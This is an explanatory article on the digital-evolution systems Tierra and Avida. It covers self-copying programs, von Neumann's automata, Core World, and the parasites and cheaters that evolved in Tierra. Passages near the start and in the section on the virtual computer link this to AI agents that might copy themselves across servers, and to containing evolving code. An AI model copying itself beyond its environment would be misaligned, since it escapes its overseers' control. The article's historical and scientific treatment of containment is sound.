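# Digital organisms in Tierra and Avida, and what they imply for software that copies itself

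## Self-copying programs and the conditions for evolution

Tierra and Avida are computer systems in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time and memory. The ecologist Thomas Ray introduced Tierra in 1990. *Harnessing Digital Evolution* (McKinley, Cheng and colleagues, 2008) dates the start of Avida to 1993, when Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began writing it at the California Institute of Technology. Each organism copies itself inside a virtual computer, which exists only as software on a real one. An organism's genome, the information it passes to its offspring, is its list of instructions.

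Biologists use Tierra and Avida to study evolution. The two systems also come up in discussions of AI systems that might copy themselves, because they are among the best-documented cases of software that copies itself imperfectly and then changes in ways nobody planned. Ray saw from the beginning that this could be hazardous. His paper on Tierra, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, gives several reasons for keeping the organisms on a virtual machine. The most urgent, he writes, is that evolution in the machine code of real computers could lead to viruses or worms that are hard to eradicate because their code keeps changing. On a virtual machine the organisms are only data, no more dangerous than a text file. An AI agent that copied itself across ordinary servers would not be contained in this way, but its copies would not necessarily evolve, because copying alone does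 not produce evolution.

### Three conditions

Evolution by natural selection needs replication, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in reproductive success between the variants. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) compares the best-known versions of these conditions. Richard Lewontin lists variation, heredity and differences in the number of offspring, which imply reproduction, while Mark Ridley's textbook lists reproduction as a separate condition. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) takes its version from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who lists replication, mutation and competition. None of these versions mentions cells or DNA, so one can ask whether a piece of software meets them.

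Godfrey-Smith argues that heredity only requires parents and offspring to resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of different generations do, so copying does not have to be faithful. Selection can also act on non-random variation, such as changes that something steers in a useful direction, although it then explains less of the result.

Reproductive success also depends partly on speed. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that both split into exactly two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual has the same number of offspring, so counting offspring alone does not distinguish the types. The daily growth factor λ of each type is the solution to 1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x)m(x), where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. This gives 2/λ = 1 for A, so λ = 2, and 2/λ² = 1 for B, so λ = √2, or about 1.41. If the population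 starts with one of each, after ten days it has 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B. In Tierra and Avida, processor time limits how fast an organism can copy itself, and much of the competition is over speed.

A computer virus that copies itself exactly meets the first condition but not the second. Some copies will spread further than others, but only because of luck or the machines they landed on, so their own copies inherit no advantage. Ray wrote that viruses and worms can replicate but, "fortunately", cannot evolve. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) wrote that they knew of no virus that had adapted to a new environment by mutation. They attributed this to engineers keeping computer memory free of noise so that programs run exactly as written. If two people release two different viruses, selection will make the faster one more common, but the process stops there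 because exact copying produces no new variants.

School timetables can also meet all three conditions, though less obviously. Suppose a school uses a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds candidate solutions, to find a timetable without clashes. The program stores a few hundred candidate timetables as data. In every generation it scores each one, selects a subset, recombines or mutates those, and moves the results into the next generation, which is the standard loop as McKinley and colleagues describe it. The program copies timetables, the copies resemble their parents, and timetables with fewer clashes leave more descendants. Godfrey-Smith would accept calling this selection, since he thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology.

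Ray does object to putting such a system in the same class as his own. The timetable does nothing; the surrounding program copies it. *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, a reference page for artificial-life researchers, offers the test of whether a mutation could leave the thing unable to replicate. No mutation can do that to a timetable, because the copying routine is in the surrounding program, which changes to the timetable can't affect. If a mutation makes a timetable terrible, it gets a bad score and the program drops it.

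In Avida, a digital organism's genome contains the instructions that copy it, line by line, into a new stretch of memory. An error in those instructions can leave the organism unable to reproduce, but other errors are harmless, and a few speed up copying. Each newborn goes into a randomly selected cell and destroys any organism already there, so lineages that copy faster displace slower ones. Both the organism and the timetable are replicators, in the sense that their features influence how often they are copied, but only the organism does its own copying, so only its copying process can evolve.

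### One description, used twice

In the 1940s, self-copying machines looked paradoxical because a machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself. In his 1948 text *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, John von Neumann started from the intuition that a machine must be more complicated than the one it builds, because it has to contain both a description of its product and the equipment to carry that description out. Complexity should then fall with every generation, but in living things it does not. There is also an infinite regress if the machine's description of itself has to cover everything inside the machine, because it must then include a description of the description, and so on.

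Von Neumann's solution has four parts:

- Automaton A builds any machine that an instruction describes.
- Automaton B copies any instruction without interpreting it, as a tape punch duplicates a tape.
- Control mechanism C makes A build the machine, makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new machine, and sets the result loose.
- Instruction I_D describes A, B and C together, a combination he calls D.

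When I_D is inserted into D, the whole reproduces. A reads I_D and builds a second D, B copies I_D, and C joins the two. I_D describes only D and doesn't need to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because B copies it without reading it. The machine uses the same description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy.

This arrangement also produces heredity. A change in I_D appears in the machine that A builds from it and in the copy that B passes on, so later generations inherit it. Damage to A's hardware normally ends with that machine, because the next one comes from the unaltered instruction. Von Neumann compared I_D to a gene and expected most changes to be lethal, with an occasional one changing traits without preventing reproduction. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, stress how much heritable change mattered to him. He set aside crystals,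 which also reproduce their own pattern, because he wanted machines capable of "inheritable mutations". His one detailed design needed roughly 200,000 grid cells for a single machine and its tape, far more than the computers of his time could handle. The first working version, somewhat simplified, dates from 1995.

Tierra and Avida do the same thing with a much simpler mechanism. The virtual processor executes the organism's list of instructions. One part of that list, the copying loop, reads the whole list as data and writes a copy of it somewhere else.

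### Fitness functions and implicit fitness

In the timetable example, the program chooses which candidates to copy using a fitness function, an explicit score written by the experimenter. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a walking robot, where the experimenter measures how far each controller takes the robot before it falls and breeds from those that went furthest. Tierra has no such score. An organism has many descendants if it copies quickly, gets hold of memory and survives long enough, though chance also plays a large part. This is implicit fitness, reproductive success that results from competition for limited resources without anyone scoring it.

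Evolution can surprise experimenters even when an explicit score determines selection. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes of evolution surprising the people who ran it, and a whole category of them concerns fitness functions that rewarded something other than what the experimenter wanted. Ray's claim that selection by a predetermined score can never be as creative as natural selection is therefore too strong. The more useful difference is that an experimenter can read a fitness function and rewrite it if it is flawed. When fitness is implicit, no piece of code specifies what is favoured. That depends on the layout of memory, how the system shares out processor time, and which other organisms are present, and it shifts as the population changes. For example, parasites appeared in Tierra although Ray had written no rule that rewarded them. A parasite lacks part of the code for copying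 and runs a neighbour's code instead, so it does well only while it has neighbours with that code.

The two kinds of selection can act on very similar code. In *Core Wars Genetics*, Perry (1991) tested programs for the game Core War in play and bred them with a genetic algorithm; random code turned into successful players within a few generations. This was explicit selection, applied to much the same code that Rasmussen's group had already left to compete without a score. Avida combines both kinds of selection. The experimenter lists tasks, mostly logic operations, and an organism that performs one receives extra processor time. It must still copy itself to leave offspring, and McKinley and colleagues point out that code for a task cannot become established in the genome at the expense of replication.

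### Early attempts that stalled

The first experiments of this kind predate both systems. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor in von Neumann's group at Princeton, filled a row of memory cells with whole numbers. Under his simplest rule, a number n copied itself n places to the right, or to the left if it was negative, and when two numbers landed on the same cell, a different number replaced them. This gave him self-reproduction and heritable mutation, but he was disappointed that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers", as Taylor and Dorin report. The three conditions guarantee that a population changes, but not that the changes lead to anything interesting.

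Barricelli then changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Groups of numbers that reproduced together appeared, and so did parasites. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues reran his experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026). They report that Barricelli found that worlds with one uniform rule produced such groups but not open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of adaptation without settling into a final state.

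Core War, which A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in 1984, introduced a wide public to self-copying programs. Two players each write a program in a simple language called Redcode, and the programs fight inside a simulated memory until one of them crashes. Dewdney reports in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* that 31 programs, all written by people, entered the first international tournament. Many Core War programs copy themselves, but like the virus, they make exact copies.

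Steen Rasmussen and three colleagues built a system that kept Redcode's ten instructions but added noise and scarcity. The 1989 report calls it VENUS, and it later became known as Core World. Whenever the MOV instruction copied a word of memory, the word could change at random into any of the ten instructions, with random operands (the numbers that tell an instruction where to act). Each address had a limited supply of computation, and at most 220 instructions could run in one update of the memory.

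Programs written by people died out in this environment, including those written for Core War. When the group seeded the memory with an eight-instruction self-copier, its copies soon broke. Some of the broken copies became loops that flooded the memory with a single instruction. Stable mixtures of instructions then formed from the remains, for example of MOV and SPL, the instruction that starts new threads of execution. These mixtures spread and withstood the noise, but then the system stopped changing. In one run, after 435,000 updates, 212 of the 220 threads were stuck on instructions that pointed back to themselves. In other runs MOV almost disappeared, and because MOV was the source of both copying and mutation, little further evolution could occur. Rasmussen and colleagues counted three successions before the process got trapped, and declined to call it open-ended.

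They put much of the blame on brittleness, because almost any change to a sophisticated program destroyed it. They also thought ten instructions too few compared with real chemistry. Ray saw nearly the opposite problem with the instruction set. Redcode's instructions carry numeric addresses, and a mutation can change the address as easily as the operation, so he counted the effective instruction set at about 10¹¹. The two complaints are compatible because Redcode has few operations but an enormous number of possible addresses. A random change therefore rarely produces a new ability and very often makes an instruction refer to a useless address. To avoid this problem, Ray gave Tierra's language 32 instructions and no numeric addresses.

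Another weakness of Core World was that its mixtures of MOV and SPL made no true copies. They grew and merged with whatever they touched, so much that Rasmussen and colleagues found it hard to tell an organism from its surroundings. The third condition is hard to apply without distinct parents and offspring to compare.

### Instance or simulation

Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, told the science writer Carl Zimmer (2005) that Avida "is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it." The argument is that evolution is whatever happens when the three conditions hold, whatever the material, and that in Avida the copying, errors and competition actually happen. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* adds that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals. Pennock qualifies his position in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007).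 He argues there that every simulation captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, that the border between simulation and instance can move with the context, and that Tierra and Avida are instances of evolution in one sense and simulations of organic evolution in another. Philippe Huneman, a philosopher of science, concludes that simulations that isolate a few causes can supply only candidate explanations for real patterns, because causes in nature are mixed with many other processes. Emily Parke argues that how much a study can teach depends on the case, not on whether it is called an experiment or a simulation. The plant comparison supports her view more than it supports the enthusiasts', since plants and animals both evolve, yet a botanist's findings do not carry over to animals without further evidence. Similarly, parasites evolved in Tierra, so self-copying code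 can evolve parasites, but whether some other self-copying code will do so depends on how its memory, copying errors and competition compare with Tierra's.

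## How Tierra works

Tierra, Spanish for Earth, is a program that simulates a computer that has never been built. Ray wrote it in about two months at the end of 1989 and first ran it on a laptop. The simulated computer has a memory, a machine language, a processor for each organism, and a small operating system that allocates processor time and kills organisms when memory runs short. Ray described the design in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991).

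### Memory and processors

All the organisms occupy one block of memory, which Ray called the soup. In most of his early runs it held 60,000 instructions, each stored in one byte. Each organism owns a stretch of the soup, where other organisms can read and execute its code but can't write. Ray compared this arrangement to a semi-permeable cell membrane.

In Tierra an organism can write to at most two stretches of memory, the one it was born in and one where it is building an offspring. Other organisms can still read and execute its code, which makes parasites possible. Core World had no such protection. Rasmussen's group largely blamed its failures on brittle code, but *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* adds a simpler cause, that programs copying themselves wrote over their neighbours.

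Each processor has four registers that hold one number each, a ten-number stack for temporary storage, a flag that records errors, and an instruction pointer that holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches the instruction at that address, executes it, and moves the pointer to the next address unless the instruction was a jump. The pointer can move outside the organism's own block of memory.

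### A language without numbers

Ordinary machine code, like Redcode, includes numbers in its instructions, which usually take up 16 to 32 bits. That allows tens of thousands to billions of bit patterns, although the processor can perform at most a few hundred different operations. The genetic code has only 64 codons (groups of three DNA letters), which stand for 20 amino acids. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), Ray argued that a random swap among 64 items is more likely to give a meaningful result than one among billions, but added that he had no data to support this.

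Tierra's instructions are five bits long, and Ray gave each of the 32 possible patterns a meaning, so a flipped bit always turns one valid instruction into another. An organism has to construct any number it needs. To get a 4, for example, it sets a register to zero, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts the bits left twice to get 2 and then 4.

Because the code contains no numbers, a jump can't include the address of its target. Ray based his solution on proteins, which bind to each other by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing and serve only as marks, written here as 0 and 1. A row of marks is a template. If the template 0 0 0 1 follows a jump, the processor searches outward in both directions for the nearest complementary template, 1 1 1 0, and continues from the end of it. Ray generally limited the search to between 200 and 400 instructions. The method works wherever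 an organism is in memory, and the nearest match may be inside a neighbouring organism.

If the search finds nothing, the processor sets the error flag, ignores the jump and goes on to the next instruction. Ray considered this tolerance of errors the first requirement for a language that can evolve, because random changes will eventually produce every kind of mistake, and none of them should stop the whole system.

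### The ancestor's copying cycle

Ray started each evolutionary run with one organism, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. He had written it to debug the simulator, and all it can do is copy itself. The template 1 1 1 1 marks its beginning and 1 1 1 0 marks its end. It goes through these steps:

1. It makes the number 4, the length of a template, and stores it.
2. It searches backward for its beginning template. The search returns the address just after the template, so the organism subtracts 4 to get its true starting address.
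3. It searches forward for its end template, adds 1 to include a spacer instruction after it, and subtracts the starting address. The result is its size, 80.
4. It requests a free stretch of memory of that size.
5. It calls its copying procedure, a loop that copies one instruction, lowers a counter by one, checks whether the counter has reached zero, and moves on to the next instruction.
6. When the counter reaches zero, it executes the instruction DIVIDE. The parent can then no longer write to the new stretch, and the offspring receives its own processor. The parent returns to step 4.

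The first copy takes 839 executed instructions. Each later copy takes 813, because the parent doesn't measure itself again. Almost all of these instructions run in the copy loop, which executes ten instructions for every one it copies, so even a small saving there speeds up reproduction considerably.

The self-measurement in steps 2 and 3 also allows genome length to evolve. A flipped bit replaces one instruction with another, which doesn't change the genome's length. But if the flip alters a template, the organism may find the wrong end, calculate the wrong size and produce an offspring of a different length. Mutations in the ancestor are likely to hit a template, since 48 of its 80 instructions are marks. Four of the five possible bit flips in a mark turn it into a different kind of instruction, and the fifth turns it into the opposite mark.

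The soup is 80% full after the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, which would have taken Ray's laptop about two minutes. It then contains about 375 organisms. Their genomes fill half the memory, and the space they have reserved for unfinished offspring takes up most of the rest.

### Mutation rates

Computers copy data so reliably that Ray had to build errors into Tierra. One kind occurs during copying, when the system flips a bit about every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, between one in 12 and one in 31 of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error, and longer genomes contain proportionally more errors.

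The system also flips a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions it executes. These background mutations can hit a living organism, an unfinished offspring or empty memory. Ray compared them to damage from cosmic rays. Because of them, even an organism that the reaper never killed would eventually mutate to death.

Tierra's processors also make occasional mistakes. An instruction that should add one to a register sometimes adds two or nothing, and a shift to the left sometimes moves the bits two places or leaves them in place. These errors do not change the genome directly, but a wrong address or count during copying can still produce an altered offspring.

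### The slicer and the reaper

The real computer that runs Tierra can execute only one organism's code at a time, so a part of the operating system called the slicer goes round a circular queue and lets each organism execute a few instructions per turn. A newborn joins the queue just ahead of its parent, so every other organism has a turn before the newborn does.

The slicer can make the number of instructions per turn proportional to sᵖ, where s is the organism's size and p is a setting Ray called the slicer power. Copying a genome takes work roughly proportional to s, so the number of turns an organism needs for one offspring is roughly proportional to s¹⁻ᵖ. Suppose an organism of 40 instructions copies itself with the same kind of loop as the ancestor:

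| Slicer power | Turns it needs, compared with the ancestor | Size favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal turns for all) | half as many | small |
| 1 | the same number | neither |
| 2 | twice as many | large |

Setting p to 1 removes only the advantage of being short or long, so an organism still gains by executing fewer instructions for each one it copies.

Ray had to add death, as he did mutation, because a program that copies itself in an endless loop never wears out on a normal computer. When the soup is about 80% full, the reaper starts to kill organisms from the top of a second queue. Newborns enter at the bottom and rise as others die above them. An organism that causes an error moves up a place, unless the organism ahead of it has made more errors. An organism moves down a place when it succeeds with either of two instructions that are hard to execute without an error, unless it has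 made more errors than the organism below. Old organisms therefore tend to die first, though badly broken ones die young. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but leaves the code there until something writes over it.

Other researchers who built similar systems chose different rules for death. Ray's 1995 report mentions one by Barton-Davis, in which an organism's processor makes more mistakes as it ages, until every operation fails and the system kills it. Gray allowed each organism six attempts to reproduce. Skipper added an instruction that kills any program that executes it. The best strategy was to carry the instruction without executing it and get other programs to execute it.

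### Which pressures Ray set

Ray built several preferences into Tierra, though he wrote no fitness function. The slicer power favours organisms of a certain size, the reaper favours those that make few errors, and limited memory favours those that copy themselves quickly. The search limit also affects selection, because an organism cannot use a template whose match is too far away. In his longest runs, Ray raised the limit to 10,000 instructions so that large organisms could evolve if size brought some advantage. He told the journalist Steven Levy that at the outset "selection favors efficiency towards the size bias we set up".

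The size setting had a large effect on genome length. When it favoured small organisms and the mutation rate was high, genomes shrank to 22 to 30 instructions, in some runs within 300 million executed instructions. When it favoured large ones, genomes usually grew to the upper hundreds and levelled off, though in one run they passed 23,000. In long runs with a neutral setting, genome lengths stayed in the eighties for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to 400 to 800 within one or two million more. *Complexity of Networks (reprise)* (2009), which used Tierra to study food webs, also treats this setting, the slicer power, as the control on pressure towards small genomes.

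The slicer also had a loophole. Tierra defines an organism's size as the amount of memory it has reserved, which usually but not always equals the length of its genome. In a run where larger organisms got proportionally longer turns, Ray found an organism with a 36-instruction genome that had reserved space for 72, which doubled its share of processor time. He had meant the rule to be neutral about size, but it rewarded organisms for reserving memory they did not need.

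Ray's claim that organisms in Tierra "invent their own fitness functions" is only partly right. He chose the initial selection pressures and could change some of them by adjusting a single number. But he had no setting for how organisms would interact, and once the soup was full, much of their success depended on those interactions.

### Why the computer is virtual

According to Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, Ray first planned to let his organisms evolve inside a real personal computer, isolated from any network, labelled "containment facility" and with metal bars over the disk drive and serial port. Levy points out that carelessness or sabotage could still have carried an evolving worm out of the machine. Such a worm could have been even harder to remove than the Internet Worm, which a Cornell student had released in 1988 and which had spread through computer networks. When Ray took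 his ideas to the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos in October 1989, two of them, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested that he instead simulate an imaginary computer whose language would work nowhere else.

Ray recalls a different objection in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993). He writes that Langton, Farmer, Walter Fontana and Stephanie Forrest doubted that anything would evolve, because random changes would turn machine code into junk, and that only Rasmussen had full faith in the approach. Forrest later said of the plan, "I thought it was hopeless" (Grow by Ginkgo, 2021). The two accounts are compatible, since a virtual computer addresses both worries. It contains the organisms, and its designer can give it a language in which random changes are less likely to break programs. Ray had already written a self-copying program for a real computer, and he translated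 it into Tierra's language to make the ancestor.

The two worries are in some tension. If random changes almost always break ordinary machine code, an escaped organism might spread like any other worm but would be unlikely to evolve. Ray noticed this and wrote that brittleness might make his other reasons for a virtual machine moot. Once he had a language that could evolve, however, containment depended heavily on no real machine being able to run it. Yet he also proposed building the best versions of Tierra's processor in silicon, which he expected to make evolution about a hundred times faster. The organisms would have been working programs on such a chip, so containing them would have required other safeguards.

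There was little evidence that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve. Ray answered the sceptics that genes are brittle too, since mutations almost always harm an organism or make no difference, and evolution depends on the rare ones that help. His ancestor program began to evolve the first time he let it run freely, on 3 January 1990. This showed that his redesigned language could evolve, but not which of his changes had been necessary. Ray wrote in 1995 that "nothing was learned about evolvability", because he had tested one language and it had worked. In 1992 he added three more languages, based on discussions at the Santa Fe Institute. He later ran 28 trials to compare all four languages, none of which was ordinary machine code. They differed in how, and how much, their organisms evolved, but he still could not tell which features were responsible.

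Ray later planned a version of Tierra that would run on many computers at once, with organisms moving between them over the internet. In *Containment* (1995), part of the proposal, he argued that this would be as safe as email. People can write malicious messages, but the mail program handles every message as data. Similarly, organisms would travel only between copies of Tierra, and the software that carried them would not evolve. The comparison holds only if the receiving software does not run what arrives as code for the real machine. Email has spread viruses when people opened attachments that did run. Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the plan.

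Ray treated network traffic as a separate problem. An organism that can't run outside Tierra can still make Tierra send a lot of data. He therefore planned a hard limit on how much each organism could send, and considered charging organisms for network access if that wasn't enough. Traffic turned out to be the more serious problem. According to Grow by Ginkgo, the project faltered because the organisms reproduced so quickly that the bandwidth became too expensive.

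## Parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters in Tierra

According to Lehman and colleagues, a complex community evolved the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the program before anything interesting happened. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. Over about a billion instructions, Ray found hosts that resisted the parasites, parasites that got round the resistance, hyperparasites that exploited the parasites, and finally organisms that exploited the hyperparasites.

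A genotype in Tierra is an exact sequence of instructions. Tierra records a new genotype once it has reproduced twice and produced at least one identical offspring. Each genotype's name combines its length with three letters for its order of appearance among recorded genotypes of that length. The ancestor, with 80 instructions, is 0080aaa, and the second recorded genotype of that length is 0080aab.

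### The first parasite

The ancestor's end template, 1 1 1 0, occupies instructions 75 to 78, counting from 0. Its copying procedure begins with another template, 1 1 0 0, at instructions 40 to 43. The two templates differ only in the third mark. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42, both of them become 1 1 1 0. Ray printed the ancestor's full code, so one can follow what an organism with this mutation does:

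1. It searches forward for its end and reaches the altered template first. The search returns the address just after that template, 44 instructions from the start.
2. It adds 1 for the spacer and subtracts its starting address, which gives a size of 45 instead of 80.
3. It requests 45 instructions of memory and searches for 1 1 0 0 in order to call its copying procedure. The procedure is still there but no longer has that template, so the search can succeed only in a neighbour.
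4. Its processor runs the neighbour's copying procedure and copies instructions 0 to 44 of the mutant.
5. The processor returns to the mutant's own code and executes DIVIDE, which releases a 45-instruction offspring.

This offspring, 0045aaa, can measure itself and request memory, but it has no working copying procedure. The altered template marks its true end, so it measures itself correctly and its offspring are also 45 instructions long. Ray dates the parasitism from 0045aaa, although the 80-instruction mutant already depends on a neighbour.

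When a parasite's processor runs a neighbouring host's copying code, the code copies the parasite because it uses the address and size in that processor's registers. The host's own processor keeps copying the host, so the host loses no processor time, but the parasite's offspring compete with the host's for memory. Ray (1996) reports in *parasites* that parasites reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they have only about half as much code to copy.

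The mutation is also likely to happen early. The ancestor's genome has 400 bits, and at Ray's usual mutation rates a soup full of ancestors should produce this bit flip about once every three to five million executed instructions. That fits when he saw parasites appear, though other mutations can also produce them.

Ray studied hosts and parasites without further evolution by setting the mutation rates to zero and requiring every organism to produce exact copies. He also used a setting that favoured small organisms. At first the parasite 0045aaa did better than its host, the ancestor. As hosts became scarce, more parasites failed to find a copying procedure within the search limit. The resulting errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, followed by the parasites.

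Ray identified these as Lotka-Volterra cycles, after a standard model of predators and prey. With H for the number of hosts and P for the number of parasites, the model is:

dH/dt = rH − aHP

dP/dt = cHP − mP

Hosts multiply at rate r when they are alone, and parasites die off at rate m when they have no hosts. The constants a and c set how much each encounter reduces the number of hosts and increases the number of parasites. In the original model, aHP is the number of prey that predators eat, but in Tierra hosts decline because parasites fill the memory and the reaper kills hosts to make room.

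### Resistance

Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted parasites. Ray put a single parasite, 0045aaa, between two 0079aab hosts, and it reproduced a little before it died out. When he repeated the test with ancestors as the hosts, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. In soups that were free to evolve, 79-instruction hosts sometimes dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

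In *Synthetic Life*, Ray (1993) explained one way such resistance works, though he did not name the genotype. The ancestor measures itself only once. Its copying procedure saves the address and size on the stack before it starts and restores them before it returns, so a parasite that has used the procedure still has its own values. The immune hosts' code does not preserve these values, so a parasite that runs it loses its correct address and size and cannot go on copying itself.

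An immune host loses its own measurements in the same way, so it has to measure itself again before each copy. In the ancestor, self-measurement adds 26 instructions to a copying cycle of 813, or about 3%. If the immune hosts needed a similar number of extra instructions, their defence slowed their copying only slightly.

The spread of immunity is harder to explain. When a parasite fails to reproduce, any organism can use the memory it would have filled, yet only the immune host bears the burden of the defence. Location may be part of the explanation. If offspring tend to end up near their parents, immune hosts would benefit more than others from the parasites they stop. A series of pictures in Ray (1996, *immunity*) shows immune hosts spreading through a soup and confining the parasites to one end of memory.

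Parasites sometimes overcame host resistance. The genotype 0051aao could coexist with 0079aab in a stable cycle. It descended from 0045aaa in a single step, in which seven instructions replaced instruction 39. That instruction is only a spacer between two templates, so the parasite lost no working code. Ray also tested the fourteen earlier 51-instruction genotypes against 0079aab, and all of them failed, so being that length was not enough.

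He could not say where the seven instructions came from or how they defeated the resistance. He later wrote that some hosts resist a parasite by losing its address and size, and that the parasite can get around this by measuring itself again before each copy, as the hosts do. The inserted instructions may have made the parasite do this, but he did not suggest that explanation.

The insertion is puzzling because Tierra's mutations only flip single bits. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, attributed much of the rearrangement of genomes to parasites, which copy inaccurately and mix code from different organisms. He suspected that parasites run into unfinished offspring and into the code of dead organisms, which the reaper leaves in memory, but he had not worked out the mechanism. These rearrangements continue when the mutation rates are zero, so he also had to require exact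 copies in his ecological experiments.

### Hyperparasites

The hyperparasite 0080gai is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite calls 0080gai's copying procedure, the procedure copies the parasite normally, then jumps to 0080gai's reproduction loop instead of returning. There the parasite's processor runs code that measures 0080gai and stores its address and size in the registers. From then on, the processor makes copies of 0080gai.

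A parasite with only hyperparasites for neighbours leaves at most one offspring. Some parasites die before they finish producing that offspring, so their numbers fall, and Ray found that hyperparasites drive parasites to extinction. Hyperparasites do not need parasites, since they can also reproduce alone.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish the informational parasitism of 0045aaa, which uses a host's code, from the energy parasitism of 0080gai, which takes processor time. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger in 1992 that energy parasitism was like a neighbour rewiring your electric lines to the house next door while you keep paying for the electricity. Parasites are vulnerable to it because, as Ray (1996) pointed out in *hyper-parasites*, an organism that runs another organism's code can lose its processor to that organism.

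Hyperparasitism resembles the immunity that Ray explained in 1993. In both cases the host measures itself repeatedly, and a parasite's processor running the host's code loses the parasite's address and size. An immune host leaves the parasite unable to copy itself properly, whereas a hyperparasite also substitutes its own address and size, so the parasite's processor copies the hyperparasite. This gives the hyperparasite extra offspring directly, which makes its spread much easier to explain than the spread of immunity.

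### Social organisms and cheaters

Once the hyperparasites had eliminated the parasites, the soup contained many nearly identical organisms. Some of their descendants could reproduce only next to similar organisms. Ray called these descendants social and gave 0061acg as his example.

After each copy, 0061acg has to return to the code at its beginning that measures its length, but its jump searches backward for a template that lies at the end of a genome. If a similar organism is just before it in memory, the processor finds the template in that neighbour's last instructions, runs past the neighbour's end and enters 0061acg at the beginning. Without such a neighbour, 0061acg cannot reproduce.

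This arrangement seems fragile, but it allows a shorter genome. The social organisms are 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three marks instead of four. Three marks allow only eight patterns instead of sixteen, so an organism has fewer labels for places in its code, but jumping through a neighbour lets it use some templates twice. Ray thought this saving explained why sociality evolved.

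He also argued that the high genetic relatedness in these soups favoured it, as relatedness does in animals. But relatedness matters in animals mainly because it can make up for what the helper loses, and here the neighbour loses nothing by helping. Another organism's processor runs the neighbour's last few instructions while the neighbour's own processor carries on. A simpler explanation is that in a uniform soup, the organism next door is likely to have the right template in the right place.

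Cheaters intercept processors as they pass from one social organism to the next. One cheater, 0027aab, has only 27 instructions. When it lies between two social organisms, a processor going from the end of one to the beginning of the other enters the cheater's code. The cheater puts its own address and size in the registers, then passes the processor on to a point just after the social organism's self-measuring code. Ray's diagram shows this return of the processor, although *Messenger* reported that the cheater refused to give it up. The social organism's code then copies the cheater, which helps explain how the cheater can be so short.

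### Parasitism and other relationships

Ecologists classify relationships largely by their effects on the two sides. In parasitism, one organism benefits from living on or using another, which is worse off but usually survives the attack. Tierra's cases fit such a scheme unevenly:

| Relationship | One side | Other side | Case in Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | loses | loses | Self-copying hosts that need the same memory |
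| Predation | gains | dies | None known; the reaper does all the killing |
| Parasitism | gains | loses | 0080gai and a parasite's processor |
| Commensalism | gains | no direct effect | 0045aaa and a host's code |
| Mutualism | gains | gains | Two halves of the ancestor |

By this measure, 0045aaa is not strictly a parasite. Ray called the relationship commensal, because 0045aaa harms its host only by competing with it for memory. In Tierra, 0045aaa counts as a parasite because it depends on another organism's copying code, whether or not it harms that organism.

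*Trophic strategies, animal diversity and body size* (Lafferty and Kuris, 2002) distinguishes predators from parasites mainly by how many victims an individual attacks during one stage of its life. A second criterion is whether a successful attack ends the victim's ability to reproduce. In Tierra, a hyperparasite's victim copies itself once and then can no longer reproduce, though it keeps running. Similarly, some parasites in nature castrate their hosts and use the energy that would have gone into the hosts' offspring.

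Ray built the mutualism in the table himself by cutting the ancestor into two organisms of 46 and 64 instructions. Both could measure themselves, but one had only the loop that requests memory and calls the copying procedure, while the other had only the procedure. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable population, each using the other's code. Ray did not know whether such pairs had ever evolved without his help.

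*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) takes the similarity between Tierra's interactions and natural ones as a sign that digital and living worlds have the same set of possible interactions. The match is looser than the names suggest, since Tierra's best-known parasite is a commensal. Ray was an ecologist, and he found familiar ecology in Tierra. He wrote that "it seems that what we see is what we know" and warned that biologists with other training would probably see other things.

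### Experiments on competition and diversity

Ray also tested how hosts of different lengths compete when there are no parasites. He started each trial with one organism of 79 instructions and one longer organism. The 79s and 80s were evenly matched and settled into a small repeating cycle, as did the 79s and 81s. The cycle between 79s and 82s became chaotic after about four million instructions, but neither side had an advantage. The 79s had no clear advantage until they faced 90s, and the 93s died out after about six million instructions.

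One shorter competitor, an organism of 89 instructions, did much worse than this pattern predicts. It had to execute about 40% more instructions than normal for each copy, and it disappeared in less than one million instructions. Length mattered mainly because it affected how long copying took.

Next, Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths in one soup. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he started the same community again with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 size classes remained after the same number of instructions, 15 of them hosts and one the parasite. He tentatively compared this to the keystone effect in ecology, where one species keeps many others from disappearing.

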